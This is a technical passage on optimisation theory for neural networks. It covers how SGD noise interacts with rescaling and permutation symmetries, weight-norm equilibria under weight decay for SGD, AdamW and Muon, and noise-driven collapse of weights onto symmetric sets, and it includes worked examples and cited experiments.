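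They also tested whether accuracy depends on anything about the noise beyond its covariance. A similar classifier reached a test accuracy of 89.4% when trained with SGD, 89.3% with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, and 75.5% with no noise. The Gaussian approximation therefore seems adequate for predicting accuracy in this setting, even if the true noise is not Gaussian.

More recently, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues extended such equations to several adaptive methods, which adjust the step for each weight. When they simulated these equations directly, the results closely followed the loss on small networks, including a residual network and a transformer. This doesn't validate stochastic gradient flow for SGD, and the zero-noise condition doesn't carry over to these methods. SignSGD, for example, uses only the sign of each gradient, so in the two-weight network with positive weights,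 both weights change by the same amount at each step. This keeps u − w constant, so the noise has a component along the orbit whenever u and w differ.

Theorists also continue to use stochastic gradient flow to model SGD itself. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) uses it with SGD's own covariance and, for simplicity, ignores the effects of finite steps.

The experiments on image classifiers and adaptive methods compare accuracy or loss, which do not change along a symmetry orbit. A diffusion model could therefore match all the accuracy and loss curves and still be wrong about the balance gap, as happens with weak isotropic noise in the two-weight network.

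## What happens in normalised layers, where only the direction of the weights matters?

When weights w feed into a normalisation layer, only their direction affects the network's output. Each symmetry orbit is a ray from the origin, and the norm ‖w‖, which an experimenter can compute directly from the weights, gives the position along it.

Without weight decay, the norm grows without limit under both SGD and isotropic diffusion, but at different rates.

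### Why every step lengthens the weights

As well as being perpendicular to w, the gradient is inversely proportional to the norm. Differentiating both sides of ℓ(cw, z) = ℓ(w, z) with respect to w gives

∇ℓ(cw, z) = (1/c)∇ℓ(w, z)

If the weight vector is twice as long, a step must also be twice as long to turn it by the same angle, so the loss changes half as fast per unit of distance.

*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, Lyu and Arora, 2020) uses the toy loss a²/(a² + b²), which depends only on the direction of (a, b). Its gradient is (½, −½) at (1, 1) and (¼, −¼) at (2, 2). A gradient descent step from (1, 1) with learning rate η = 0.1 leads to (0.95, 1.05) and raises the squared norm from 2 to 2.005.

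By Pythagoras' theorem, one SGD step gives exactly

‖w_{t+1}‖² = ‖w_t‖² + η²‖g_B‖²

Write G² for the average squared length of the minibatch gradient when w is rescaled to norm 1. At norm ‖w‖, the average is G²/‖w‖², so the squared norm grows by η²G²/‖w‖² per step. The fourth power of the norm then grows by about 2η²G² per step, whatever the norm is. If G stays constant,

‖w_t‖⁴ ≈ ‖w_0‖⁴ + 2η²G²t

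Once the norm of the weights is much larger than its initial value, it grows like the fourth root of the number of steps. Stochastic gradient flow gives the same law, but with only the part of G² that comes from minibatch noise.

### The growth rate as a test

In the isotropic diffusion model, the kicks don't get weaker as the norm grows. For D weights, Itô's lemma gives an average squared norm of ‖w_0‖² + s²Dt after time t. The norm therefore grows like the square root of time. If training runs sixteen times as long, the norm doubles under SGD and quadruples under isotropic diffusion, provided the initial norm is negligible.

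Under the isotropic model, the norm also fluctuates, but in a large layer these fluctuations are much harder to measure than the growth rate. With 10,000 weights, their standard deviation is only about 0.7% of the norm.

This test mainly shows how the strength of the noise depends on the norm. If we remove the component of the isotropic noise along the ray, the squared norm grows at the rate s²(D − 1) instead of s²D, so the norm still grows as the square root of time. Noise shaped like the Gauss–Newton matrix makes the norm grow as the fourth root of time, because that matrix shrinks like 1/‖w‖², as SGD's noise covariance does. We therefore cannot distinguish this noise from SGD's by the growth rate.

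G also changes during training, usually as the network's errors change, so a measured curve need not follow an exact fourth root. An experimenter can avoid this problem by pausing training, doubling w, and comparing the next few steps with those of an unmodified copy. The two networks compute the same function, so G is the same. The squared norm of the doubled weights should grow a quarter as fast as the copy's under SGD, but equally fast under isotropic diffusion.

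Norm growth also slows learning. A step turns w by an angle of roughly ηG/‖w‖², and researchers call η/‖w‖² the effective learning rate. By the fourth-root law, this angle is 1/√(2t) late in training, regardless of η and G. At a constant learning rate, it is 0.01 radians after 5,000 steps and 0.001 after 500,000.

### The equilibrium with weight decay

Weight decay of strength λ multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. This is the same as the earlier penalty γ‖w‖² with λ = 2γ. When ηλ is small, it reduces the squared norm by about 2ηλ‖w‖² per step, while the gradient adds η²G²/‖w‖². The two effects cancel when

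‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ)

At this norm, the angle ηG/‖w‖² equals √(2ηλ), which does not depend on G. A layer with larger gradients has a larger weight norm, but its weights rotate at the same rate.

For example, let η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and G = 1. Then ‖w‖⁴ = 100, so ‖w‖² = 10 and the norm is about 3.16. Weight decay removes 0.001 from the squared norm at each step, and the gradient adds the same amount. The weights turn by √0.0001 = 0.01 radians per step, or about 0.6 degrees. If G were 10, the norm would be 10 and the angle would still be 0.01 radians.

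The distance of ‖w‖⁴ from its equilibrium value shrinks by a factor of e in about 1/(4ηλ) steps. In the example this is 5,000 steps, or 13 passes through CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128.

Isotropic diffusion produces the same rotation. At equilibrium, each kick must add as much squared length as weight decay removes, so the kick must be √(2ηλ) times as long as the weights. Measuring the predicted rotation in a real network therefore doesn't show that the noise has SGD's shape.

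The equilibrium norm distinguishes the models. If the noise coefficient s is proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so that s² = kη for some constant k, the average squared norm settles at kηD/(2λ). The effective learning rate η/‖w‖² then depends on λ but not on η. Under SGD, the effective learning rate is √(2ηλ)/G, so lowering η has the same effect as lowering λ by the same factor.

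An experiment by Li and colleagues separates these predictions, though it wasn't designed to. They trained two copies of a residual network on CIFAR-10 without momentum, halving η seven times in one run and λ seven times in the other, at the same points in training. In the isotropic model, the two runs' final effective learning rates would differ by a factor of 128. Under SGD with constant G, both would fall by a factor of about 11. The two runs had almost the same effective learning rate for most of training, which supports SGD's noise law over constant isotropic noise.

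### Which results prove the equilibrium?

The calculation above gives a norm at which the two effects cancel, but it doesn't prove that training reaches it. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that earlier derivations, including van Laarhoven's in 2017, assumed that the norm had already settled. Van Laarhoven justified this by saying that the weights hardly change once optimisation is nearly finished. But at equilibrium the weights still turn by √(2ηλ) at every step, so optimisation has not finished.

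Wan and colleagues prove that the squared norm converges for SGD if the following conditions hold:

- ηλ is much smaller than 1.
- The expected squared length of the unit-norm gradient, G², stays constant, and its variance is bounded.
- The squared length of this gradient never falls too far below G².

The mean squared error of the squared norm then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 4ηλ per step, down to a floor proportional to η². They argue that G² needs to be constant only locally, because the norm can follow slow changes in it. They also prove a version of this result for SGD with momentum, under modified conditions.

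Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in continuous time. If the total gradient noise at unit norm is roughly constant, their equation for the norm implies that the norm converges. Ziyin and colleagues say this work assumes that the fixed point exists, which is unfair to its treatment of the norm. Their own fixed-point theorem does not assume constant noise, but it considers only a single ray.

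None of these results guarantees a steady norm when the network fits every example. G then approaches zero, and so does the equilibrium norm. Weight decay shrinks the weights until the gradient, which grows like 1/‖w‖, becomes large enough for a finite step to overshoot. Li and colleagues saw this when they trained a residual network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-data gradient descent. The network easily reached 100% training accuracy but could not stay there. Gradient flow avoids this problem on their toy loss, because weight decay doesn't affect the direction and the steps are infinitely small.

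### Measurements in image classifiers

Wan and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs with η = 0.2 and λ = 0.0001. The predicted rotation per step is √(2ηλ), or 0.0063 radians, for plain SGD and √(2ηλ/(1 + α)), or 0.0046 radians, with momentum α = 0.9. In the convolutional layer they tracked, the measured rotations and norms agreed well with the theory in both runs. The run with momentum reached equilibrium sooner.

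Practitioners usually lower the learning rate during training, which moves the equilibrium. In a second ImageNet experiment, Wan and colleagues started at η = 0.1 and divided it by ten after epochs 30, 60 and 80. By their formula, the weight norm needs at least ln(10)(1 − α)/(4ηλ) steps to adjust, where η is the new learning rate. That is about 58,000 steps (12 epochs) for the first cut and 580,000 steps (115 epochs) for the second. The measured rotation reached its predicted value within 15 epochs of the first cut. It stayed below the predicted value after the later cuts because training ended before the norm had adjusted.

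They then divided the weights by the fourth root of ten, about 1.78, at each cut. This moved the norm directly to its new equilibrium value, and the rotation stayed close to the theory's prediction throughout. In the isotropic model with s² proportional to η, the right factor would have been √10, about 3.16.

### Do the network's outputs reach an equilibrium too?

Even after the weight norm has settled, the network may still depend on its initial weights. Li and colleagues conjecture that the distribution of the network's outputs also becomes independent of those weights, after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). They call ηλ the intrinsic learning rate and their claim the fast equilibrium conjecture. Standard bounds for diffusion models allow the time to grow exponentially in 1/η, which would be far longer than any training run.

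They tested this on MNIST with a small convolutional network that they had made exactly scale-invariant. They compared three schedules, with 500 runs each:

- The first kept η and λ at 0.1.
- The second started with η four times as large and halved it every 40 epochs.
- The third did the same with λ.

From epoch 81 onwards, all three schedules had the same ηλ, and their average training and test errors were nearly the same. They stayed that way after the researchers switched off weight decay and lowered the learning rate at epoch 121. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, five networks with different random schedules for the first 500 epochs all later reached a test accuracy of about 95%.

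To test the predicted speed, they brought VGG16, another image classifier, to equilibrium, then divided η by ten and multiplied λ by ten. This left ηλ unchanged but cut the effective learning rate to a tenth. The number of steps the network needed to recover was almost proportional to 1/(ηλ).

The weights themselves do not seem to become independent of their initial values this quickly. Averaging the weights of two networks from the same run raised test accuracy by 2%, whereas earlier studies found no such benefit for networks with different initial weights. This suggests that each run stays in its own region of weight space. The conjecture therefore concerns the network's outputs and remains unproved.

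It also gives an explanation for why test error often rises slowly after a cut in the learning rate. Dividing η by ten immediately divides the effective learning rate by ten. As the norm of the weights then shrinks, the effective learning rate recovers until it is only √10 times lower than before the cut, and the noise in the direction of the weights increases again.

### Adaptive optimisers

AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, divides an average of recent gradients for each weight by the typical size of those gradients. Its updates therefore don't get shorter when the gradients do. In *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi derive the equilibrium for AdamW and several other optimisers by treating training as a random walk dominated by minibatch noise. For AdamW, the squared norm of D weights follows

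‖w_{t+1}‖² ≈ (1 − ηλ)²‖w_t‖² + η²D

on average. Without weight decay, this gives square-root growth. The table compares AdamW, with momentum coefficient β, with the two models of SGD.

| | Growth of ‖w‖ without weight decay | ‖w‖ at equilibrium | Rotation per step at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | t^(1/4) | (ηG²/(2λ))^(1/4) | √(2ηλ) |
| Isotropic diffusion, s² = kη | t^(1/2) | √(kηD/(2λ)) | √(2ηλ) |
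| AdamW | t^(1/2) | √(ηD/(2λ)) | √(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)) |

Square-root growth in an AdamW run results from the way AdamW rescales the gradients, so it is not evidence of isotropic gradient noise. The growth-rate test therefore works only for SGD.

Kosson and colleagues measured rotation in ResNet-50 trained with momentum SGD, and in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model trained with AdamW and modified to make its neurons scale-invariant. In both networks, the scale-invariant layers converged to the predicted rotation. The last layer of ResNet-50, which is not scale-invariant, rotated somewhat more slowly. In an unmodified GPT-2, rotation was still often close to the prediction.

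They also tested whether controlling rotation could replace weight decay. They fixed the norms and rotated the weights at AdamW's equilibrium rate from the first step. On one GPT-2 task, the final loss was 3.18 with both this method and ordinary AdamW, compared with 3.21 without weight decay. But on a translation task, the quality score fell from 34.6 to 20.0. The weight decay in the original run had been too weak to bring it near equilibrium, so the imposed rotation was much too slow. After light tuning, the score was 34.7.

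Adding a weight penalty to the loss in Adam works differently from AdamW's separate decay step, because Adam also rescales the penalty's gradient. With the penalty, each layer's equilibrium rotation depends on the size of its gradients. Kosson and colleagues found that in an image classifier trained with the best settings for the penalty, some layers turned about 30 times faster than others, while the layers turned at similar rates under AdamW. Accuracy was about 0.5% lower than with AdamW, and forcing the layers to turn at equal rates roughly closed the gap.

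### Norm and rotation in language-model training

Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, sets all the singular values of its averaged gradient to the same value before each step, so the length of its updates depends on the matrix's dimensions, not the gradient's size. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) calculate that the equilibrium norm is roughly proportional to √(η/λ) for both Muon and AdamW, and that the rotation depends mainly on ηλ.

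Their formulas assume that the weights have been training indefinitely and that the gradients are independent, isotropic Gaussians. Isotropic gradients violate the symmetry because they have a component along the weights. This matters less for AdamW and Muon than for SGD, because AdamW and Muon fix the length of the update and the component along the weights is only one direction among the many in a large matrix.

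Wen and colleagues tested the prediction with two AdamW runs that had the same ηλ, one with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2, the other with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The training losses nearly coincided, and the query and key matrices they measured had roughly twice the norm in the second run. This agrees with AdamW's square-root law, since η/λ was four times as large in that run, whereas SGD's fourth-root law would have given a factor of 1.4. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the norms of the query, key and value matrices rose as the learning rate warmed up and fell as it decayed. The gradients grew late in training, as expected when the weight norms shrink.

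They also propose Hyperball, a method that fixes both the weight norm and the update length. They estimate that AdamW would need 20–30% more data than Muon with Hyperball to reach the same loss at 1.2 billion parameters, but only about 10% more than Muon with weight decay. Because Hyperball also fixes the update length, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm.

With ordinary weight decay, the equilibrium weight norm depends on the learning rate. One remedy is to make the decay step proportional to λη² instead of λη. If each update has length ηa, where a is fixed, decay balances the growth from updates when 2λη²‖w‖² = η²a², ignoring correlations between updates. The equilibrium norm is then a/√(2λ), which does not depend on the learning rate. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab used this rule with Muon to train its large model Inkling,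 and reported that the overall size of the weights stayed stable across training runs of different lengths.

Even long runs may not reach equilibrium. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) applies the same scaling to AdamW and finds more stable weight and gradient norms in an image transformer trained on ImageNet, but the model still did not seem to be in a steady state after 300 epochs.

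*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of the norm without assuming an equilibrium. For optimisers with fixed update lengths, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖ rather than η/‖w‖². The researchers trained pairs of models with very different learning rates and norms but the same effective learning rate at every step. Across 26 comparisons with AdamW, Muon and Signum (an optimiser based on the signs of averaged gradients), the median difference between the loss curves was 0.0025. By comparison, changing only the random seed in one of these set-ups produced differences of 0.011 to 0.016.

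They also reproduced the effect of weight decay without using it. They trained one AdamW model with λ = 0.1 and another with λ = 0, and adjusted the second model's learning rate to match the first model's ratio. The loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average.

Transformers are not exactly scale-invariant, so scale invariance cannot fully explain these results. Each block adds its output to its input, for example, so rescaling the input changes the balance between the two. Liu and colleagues also found that making a model more scale-invariant can make the match worse. Removing the normalisation of queries and keys raised the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Fixing the learnable multipliers in the remaining normalisation layers then made the model more scale-invariant but raised the difference to 0.0184. The symmetry alone therefore cannot explain why the ratio predicts the loss so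 well, and the mechanism is still unknown.

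## Why can SGD settle at symmetric points that the loss disfavours?

A discrete symmetry, such as swapping two neurons, has no continuous orbit for SGD to drift along, but it leaves some weight settings unchanged. For the swap, these are the settings in which the two neurons are identical. Once SGD is exactly on this set, it cannot leave. Strong minibatch noise can pull the weights onto the set even where the loss slopes away from it.

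### Sets that SGD cannot leave

Suppose two neurons contribute u₁σ(w₁x) + u₂σ(w₂x) to the output, and both have u = 2 and w = 1. Together they compute the same function as a single neuron with u = 4 and w = 1. Let e be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The derivative with respect to each outgoing weight is then eσ(x), and the derivative with respect to each incoming weight is 2exσ′(x). Both neurons receive the same update on every example, so they stay identical and continue to act as one neuron.

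A dead neuron, with u = w = 0, is stuck for a similar reason. If σ(0) = 0, as for ReLU and tanh, the derivative with respect to u is eσ(0) = 0. The derivative with respect to w contains the factor u, so it is zero too.

Both cases follow from a reflection Q that leaves the loss on every example unchanged. Differentiating ℓ(Qθ, z) = ℓ(θ, z) at a point where Qθ = θ gives Q∇ℓ(θ, z) = ∇ℓ(θ, z). Q therefore leaves the gradient unchanged too, so an SGD step from such a point leads to another point that Q leaves unchanged. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) use the term "invariant set" for a set that SGD cannot leave. They show that the symmetry only needs to hold approximately near the set, so the result also covers activation functions such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A hidden layer of 512 neurons has 512 invariant sets with one dead neuron and 130,816 with two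 identical neurons.

Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, shows that the continuous symmetries of neural networks often contain reflections as well:

| Symmetry | Reflection it contains | Weights that SGD cannot leave |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of two single weights u and w | swap u and w | u = w |
| Rescaling of two groups of weights | flip every sign in both groups | both groups zero |
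| Rotation of the hidden neurons in a linear network | reverse one direction among the hidden neurons | both matrices lose that direction, so their rank falls |
| Permutation | swap two neurons | two identical neurons |

Isotropic noise moves the weights off any of these symmetric sets immediately. For example, it perturbs two identical neurons independently, so they differ after a single step. Ziyin used this to free trapped weights in a linear regression in which each coefficient was a product of two weights. Training on ten tasks in succession left more and more weights with a vanishing gradient. Adding Gaussian noise of variance 0.0001 to the gradient reduced the number of such weights to the level seen in ordinary regression, as did shifting every weight by a small fixed random amount, which removes the symmetry. Ziyin used Adam without momentum rather than plain SGD, but its updates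 also vanish when the gradient is exactly zero.

### When does the set attract?

SGD's inability to leave a set matters only if training gets close to that set. Random initial weights are almost never exactly on it, so we need to know whether nearby weights move towards it.

Let z be the distance from the set in some direction across it. Yang and Ziyin show that, at a symmetric point, reflecting the Hessian leaves it unchanged. The Hessian therefore doesn't couple directions across the set to directions within it. Close to the set, the gradient on an example is then h(x)z, where h(x) is the curvature of that example's loss across the set. If h is the average of h(x) and c is its variance over the examples, stochastic gradient flow gives

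dz = −hz dt + √(Tc) z dW

The noise shrinks in proportion to the distance. It is easier to see what this does on a logarithmic scale, where Itô's lemma gives

d log|z| = −(h + Tc/2) dt + √(Tc) dW

The set attracts SGD if h + Tc/2 is positive and repels it if h + Tc/2 is negative. If h is positive, the loss rises away from the set, so gradient flow approaches it too. If h is negative, the set is at a saddle or a local maximum and gradient flow leaves it, but SGD still approaches it if T exceeds −2h/c.

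A quantity that grows and then shrinks by the same percentage ends up smaller than it started. This effect produces both the noise term Tc/2 and the shrinking gap in the two-weight network. The average distance can be misleading. With h = −1 and Tc = 4, the average of |z| grows like eᵗ because a few runs reach enormous distances, even though a typical run shrinks like e⁻ᵗ.

In SGD, one step multiplies z by 1 − ηh_B, where h_B is the average curvature on the minibatch. According to Ziyin, the distance |z| shrinks to zero exactly when the average of log|1 − ηh_B| over minibatches is negative. This condition applies to a single direction and assumes that the weights within the set move slowly enough for the curvatures to stay fixed.

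Suppose half the examples have curvature −3 and half have curvature 1, and the batch size is 1. The average curvature is −1, so full-data gradient descent multiplies the distance from the symmetric set by 1 + η each step and moves away at every learning rate. SGD with η = 0.1 multiplies the distance by 1.3 or 0.9. One step of each kind multiplies it by 1.17, so SGD moves away too. But with η = 0.8, the factors are 3.4 and 0.2, whose product is 0.68, so SGD collapses onto the set. The exact threshold for collapse is η = 2/3, compared with 0.5 in stochastic gradient flow. SGD escapes again above about η = 1.22.

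With several directions across the set, the noise can have the opposite effect. Kicks at right angles to the current displacement increase the distance, just as they lengthen the weights in a normalised layer. Chen and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for attraction that accounts for this. If the noise is equally strong in k directions, the condition becomes

h + Tc(1 − k/2) > 0

For one direction (k = 1), this is the earlier result. For two, the noise has no net effect, and for three or more, it drives the weights away from the symmetric point. A neuron usually has many weights, so whether noise kills it depends on how the noise is distributed among them, not only on the one-dimensional threshold.

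Weight decay also favours symmetric points, even without noise. Replacing the weights by the nearest symmetric point always reduces their norm. At a small distance z from the set of symmetric points, the loss changes in proportion to z² and weight decay adds a penalty γz², so a finite γ is enough to make the symmetric point a minimum. In ordinary linear regression, by contrast, the loss generally has a slope at zero, so the penalty can shrink a coefficient but cannot make it exactly zero.

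### Do real networks collapse?

Chen and colleagues checked the threshold on the loss (θ² − μ)²/4, which has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. With noise of strength ζθ, the condition predicts collapse to the maximum when ζ exceeds √(2μ). In their simulations, the fraction of runs near zero jumped at this value. They found a similar jump in a single-neuron network with noisy target outputs, where they counted how many of 1,000 runs ended within 0.01 of the origin.

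They then trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with GELU in place of ReLU to avoid ReLU's additional rescaling symmetry. After 100,000 steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, some layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly the same incoming weights. The neurons in a cluster also had nearly the same outgoing weights, as the theory of identical neurons requires.

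To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues counted a neuron as vanished if the norm of its weights was below 10% of the largest in the layer, and two neurons as identical if they differed by at most about 10% of their norms. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent neurons fell sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512.

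Batch size had no such simple effect, which surprised Chen and colleagues. The condition depends on η/S, so smaller batches should cause more collapse. The learning-rate result is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because a higher learning rate also increases finite-step effects and the distance the weights travel.

In an experiment by Ziyin, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128 developed blocks of neurons with similar activity in its second-to-last layer when weight decay was on. Such blocks were rare without weight decay, although the minibatch noise was still there, so noise alone was evidently not enough in that layer at that noise level.

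Ziyin's experiments on smaller models separate the causes better, because they use no weight decay and compare each model with a version that lacks the symmetry. The first experiment trained a linear regression with 200 inputs for 100,000 steps with a batch size of 1. SGD never reached a sparse solution at any learning rate with ordinary coefficients, but when each coefficient was written as a product uw, higher learning rates drove more of the coefficients to zero.

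In the second, Ziyin trained a product of two 200 × 200 matrices to learn a noisy linear function. The rank of the learned matrix fell as gradient noise grew. When Ziyin added the identity to each factor, which removes the rotation symmetry, the matrix always kept full rank.

### Why a long phase at a high learning rate may help

Chen and colleagues argue that collapse can help a network by removing the parts that would fit noise in the data. They study a two-layer linear network that learns from noisy examples of a simpler linear function. Under several assumptions, including balanced layers and weights that start out aligned with the data, the network learns each independent input–output pattern separately. A pattern of strength s grows from near zero at the exponential rate 2s − ηζ², where ζ is the amplitude of the noise. Patterns weaker than ηζ²/2 collapse, and these are mostly the ones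 that come from noise in the examples.

The effect can outlast the high learning rate. If ηζ² = 0.2, a pattern of strength 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. If the learning rate then drops to a tenth, ηζ² falls to 0.02 and the pattern grows at a rate of 0.08. Each step also covers a tenth as much time, so undoing one step at the high learning rate takes 12.5 steps at the low one. A long first phase can therefore keep weak patterns out of the network until training ends.

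Chen and colleagues tested the idea on their image classifiers. With a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps. Yet the longer they waited before dropping the rate to 0.01, the higher the final accuracy and the fewer the independent neurons. The theory predicts this, but the two trends could also share a cause, since they did not test whether preventing the collapse would remove the gain in accuracy.

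### A long-run distribution with an exact formula

Attraction is a local property, so it doesn't give the distribution of the weights when the symmetric set repels them but the noise is still strong. Ziyin and colleagues found this distribution exactly for a model with D hidden layers. The model consists of one or more subnetworks, each of which multiplies its input by D + 1 scalar weights. If vᵢ is the product of the weights in subnetwork i and v is the sum of all the vᵢ, the loss on an example (x, y) is (vx − y)². Ordinary linear regression has D = 0, and the two-weight network has D = 1.

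The law of balance makes the problem solvable. It brings the weights within each subnetwork to equal size, so one number per subnetwork is enough. In the two-weight network, u = w and v = u². For the data used earlier, where y equals x plus noise of variance 1, stochastic gradient flow then becomes

dv = −4v(v − 1) dt + 4TvN(v) dt + 4v√(TN(v)) dW, with N(v) = 1 + 2(v − 1)²

N(v) is a quarter of Var(g), the noise in the derivative with respect to the product uw. The first term is the slope of the loss. The second is the Itô correction from squaring u. For positive v, the long-run density is

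p(v) ∝ v^(1/(6T) − 3/2) · N(v)^(−1 − 1/(12T)) · exp(−arctan(√2(v − 1))/(6√2 T))

Each factor has a separate role:

- The power of v describes the contest near zero. The correlation between x and y pushes v upwards, which contributes 1/(6T), and the noise pulls it towards zero, which contributes −3/2.
- The power of N(v) makes values far from 1 unlikely, because the noise there is strong and the weights do not stay long.
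- The exponential tilts the distribution towards smaller v. It stays between two positive limits, about 3.1 and 0.16 at T = 0.1, so it can't decide whether the density has a finite integral.

For other data, the two exponents are T_c/(2T) − 3/2 and −1 − T_c/(4T), where T_c is a threshold that depends on x and y. When D = 1, the density doesn't depend on the number of subnetworks.

### The threshold for losing all the weights

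Near the origin, g is approximately −2xy, because the network's output is almost zero. With u = w, the weight u then has an average growth rate of 2E[xy] and a noise variance of 4T·Var[xy] relative to its size. In the attraction condition, this means h = −2E[xy] and c = 4Var[xy], so log u drifts at the rate

2E[xy] − 2T·Var[xy]

The drift is zero at

T_c = E[xy]/Var[xy]

Above T_c, the weights collapse to zero even though the origin is a saddle. For the data here, E[xy] = 1 and Var[xy] = 3, so T_c = E[xy]/Var[xy] = 1/3. The density gives the same threshold, since its integral near v = 0 is finite only if the exponent of v is greater than −1, which requires T < 1/3. Weight decay γ lowers the threshold to (E[xy] − γ)/Var[xy].

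The density changes gradually as T approaches the threshold. Below T = 1/9, it is zero at v = 0 and has a single peak. Between 1/9 and about 0.20, it is infinite at v = 0 but still has a second peak further out. Between about 0.20 and 1/3, the second peak is gone and the density falls steadily as v moves away from zero.

T_c describes SGD itself poorly in this example. Reaching T = 1/3 requires a learning rate of 1/3 with a batch size of 1, and a higher one with larger batches. The continuous-time model is unreliable at such learning rates. Near the origin, an SGD step with a batch size of 1 multiplies u + w by 1 + 2ηxy. For η = 1/3, the average of log|1 + 2ηxy| is about +0.33, so SGD leaves the origin quickly. Ziyin and colleagues derive a correction for finite steps that lowers the threshold to E[xy]/E[x²y²], or 1/4 here, but SGD with a batch size of 1 also leaves the origin at that value.

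The threshold T_c is much more accurate when the data are noisier. If the noise in y has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, T_c is 1/102, or about 0.0098. Under Ziyin's exact condition, the threshold learning rate for a batch size of 1 is then about 0.009. Noise can therefore make SGD drive all the weights in this model to zero, but with small steps this happens only when the noise in the data far exceeds the signal.

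No such threshold exists for D of 2 or more. Near the origin, log u drifts at 2E[xy]u^(D−1) − 2T·Var[xy]u^(2D−2). The second term shrinks faster as u approaches zero, so the first term, the signal, is larger close enough to the origin at any noise level. SGD still leaves the origin slowly because both terms are tiny there. In very deep models, the density depends on width and depth through the ratio of width to depth, divided by T, so adding layers acts like adding noise. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that a model far deeper than it is wide collapses to zero.

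### Fluctuations that shrink as the noise grows

In linear regression, more noise always means more fluctuation. In the two-weight network, the fluctuation first grows and then vanishes, which Ziyin and colleagues call fluctuation inversion. Integrating the density numerically for the data above gives:

| T | Mean of uw | Variance of uw | Excess loss, two weights | Excess loss, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
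| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

The variance shrinks because the weights approach a point where their gradient noise is zero, not because the network fits the data better. At T = 0.4, the network outputs zero for every input and has an excess loss of 1. Regression does better than the two-weight network at every noise level below T_c and worse above it.

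### Learning the right sign

Regression can temporarily learn the wrong sign. At T = 0.1, its coefficient v is negative about 0.7% of the time, although the best value is 1. In a model with at least one hidden layer, no subnetwork keeps the wrong sign in the long run, a property Ziyin and colleagues call sign coherence.

If the two-weight network reaches balance with the wrong sign, so that u = −w, then v = −u², and moving the weights away from zero makes the output worse. Near the origin, the curvature along this line is +2 instead of −2, so log|u| drifts at −(2 + 6T). The slope and the noise both push the weights to zero at any noise level.

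With several subnetworks, contributions of opposite sign cannot both survive unless the model fits every example and the noise vanishes. The outcome for contributions of the same sign depends on depth. With D = 1, they keep the ratio they have when the subnetworks reach balance. With D of 2 or more, the noise gradually makes them equal. Under gradient flow, balanced subnetworks of different sizes would not become equal in this way.

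### Dependence on the starting point

For linear regression with noisy targets, the long-run distribution doesn't depend on the initial coefficient, but in the deeper models it can depend on the initial weights, because weights that start at exactly zero stay there at any noise level. Any mixture of the density p(v) and a spike at v = 0 is therefore stationary, and the starting point determines the size of the spike.

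Below T_c, the spike appears only for special initial weights. For example, a two-weight network that starts with exactly u = −w would end at zero, but it would eventually escape to the positive side if the two weights differed even slightly in size. In models with D of 2 or more, the initial weights also affect the density itself, through the number of nonzero subnetworks.

### How often are the weights far from the best fit?

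For large v, the density with D ≥ 1 falls off as a power of v with exponent 5 − 3/(D + 1). The exponent is 3.5 for one hidden layer, 4 for two, and approaches 5 as the depth increases. It doesn't depend on the noise level or the data. In regression, the exponent is 2 + 1/(2T) for the data here, which gives 7 at T = 0.1 and 3 at T = 0.5.

The difference arises because the slope of the loss and the noise both grow with v, but the noise grows faster in models with hidden layers. Far from the best fit in these models, only the noise matters, so changing T changes how fast the weights move but not the shape of the tail. In regression, the slope and the noise stay comparable, so the noise level determines how heavy the tail is. With a hidden layer, the expected loss stays finite because the exponent is above 3, which keeps the variance of v finite.

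The finite variance in continuous time does not rule out divergence in SGD, which could diverge from some values in the tail. With η = 0.1 and u = w, a full-data gradient step multiplies both weights by 1 − 0.2(v − 1). When v is above 11, this factor is below −1, so each step makes the weights larger in magnitude.

### Do the results extend to nonlinear networks?

Ziyin and colleagues simulated two small tanh networks, one computing tanh(vx) with a single trained weight and the other computing w·tanh(ux) with two. The single-weight network sometimes learned the wrong sign, but the two-weight network never did. They also increased the noise level while training either only the incoming weight of a tanh network or both weights. When they trained only the incoming weight, its size grew as training became unstable, whereas when they trained both, the fluctuations disappeared before training became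 unstable.

The tanh network has no exact rescaling symmetry, but tanh is close to linear near zero, so the symmetry holds approximately for small weights. The simulations suggest that behaviour near the origin doesn't depend on exact linearity. This is plausible for sign coherence and fluctuation inversion, because both involve weights collapsing to zero. The simulations provide no evidence for the tail exponents, because the linear approximation fails for large inputs, where tanh levels off. They also cover only a single neuron with one input, where the noise can push the weights near the set along only one direction.

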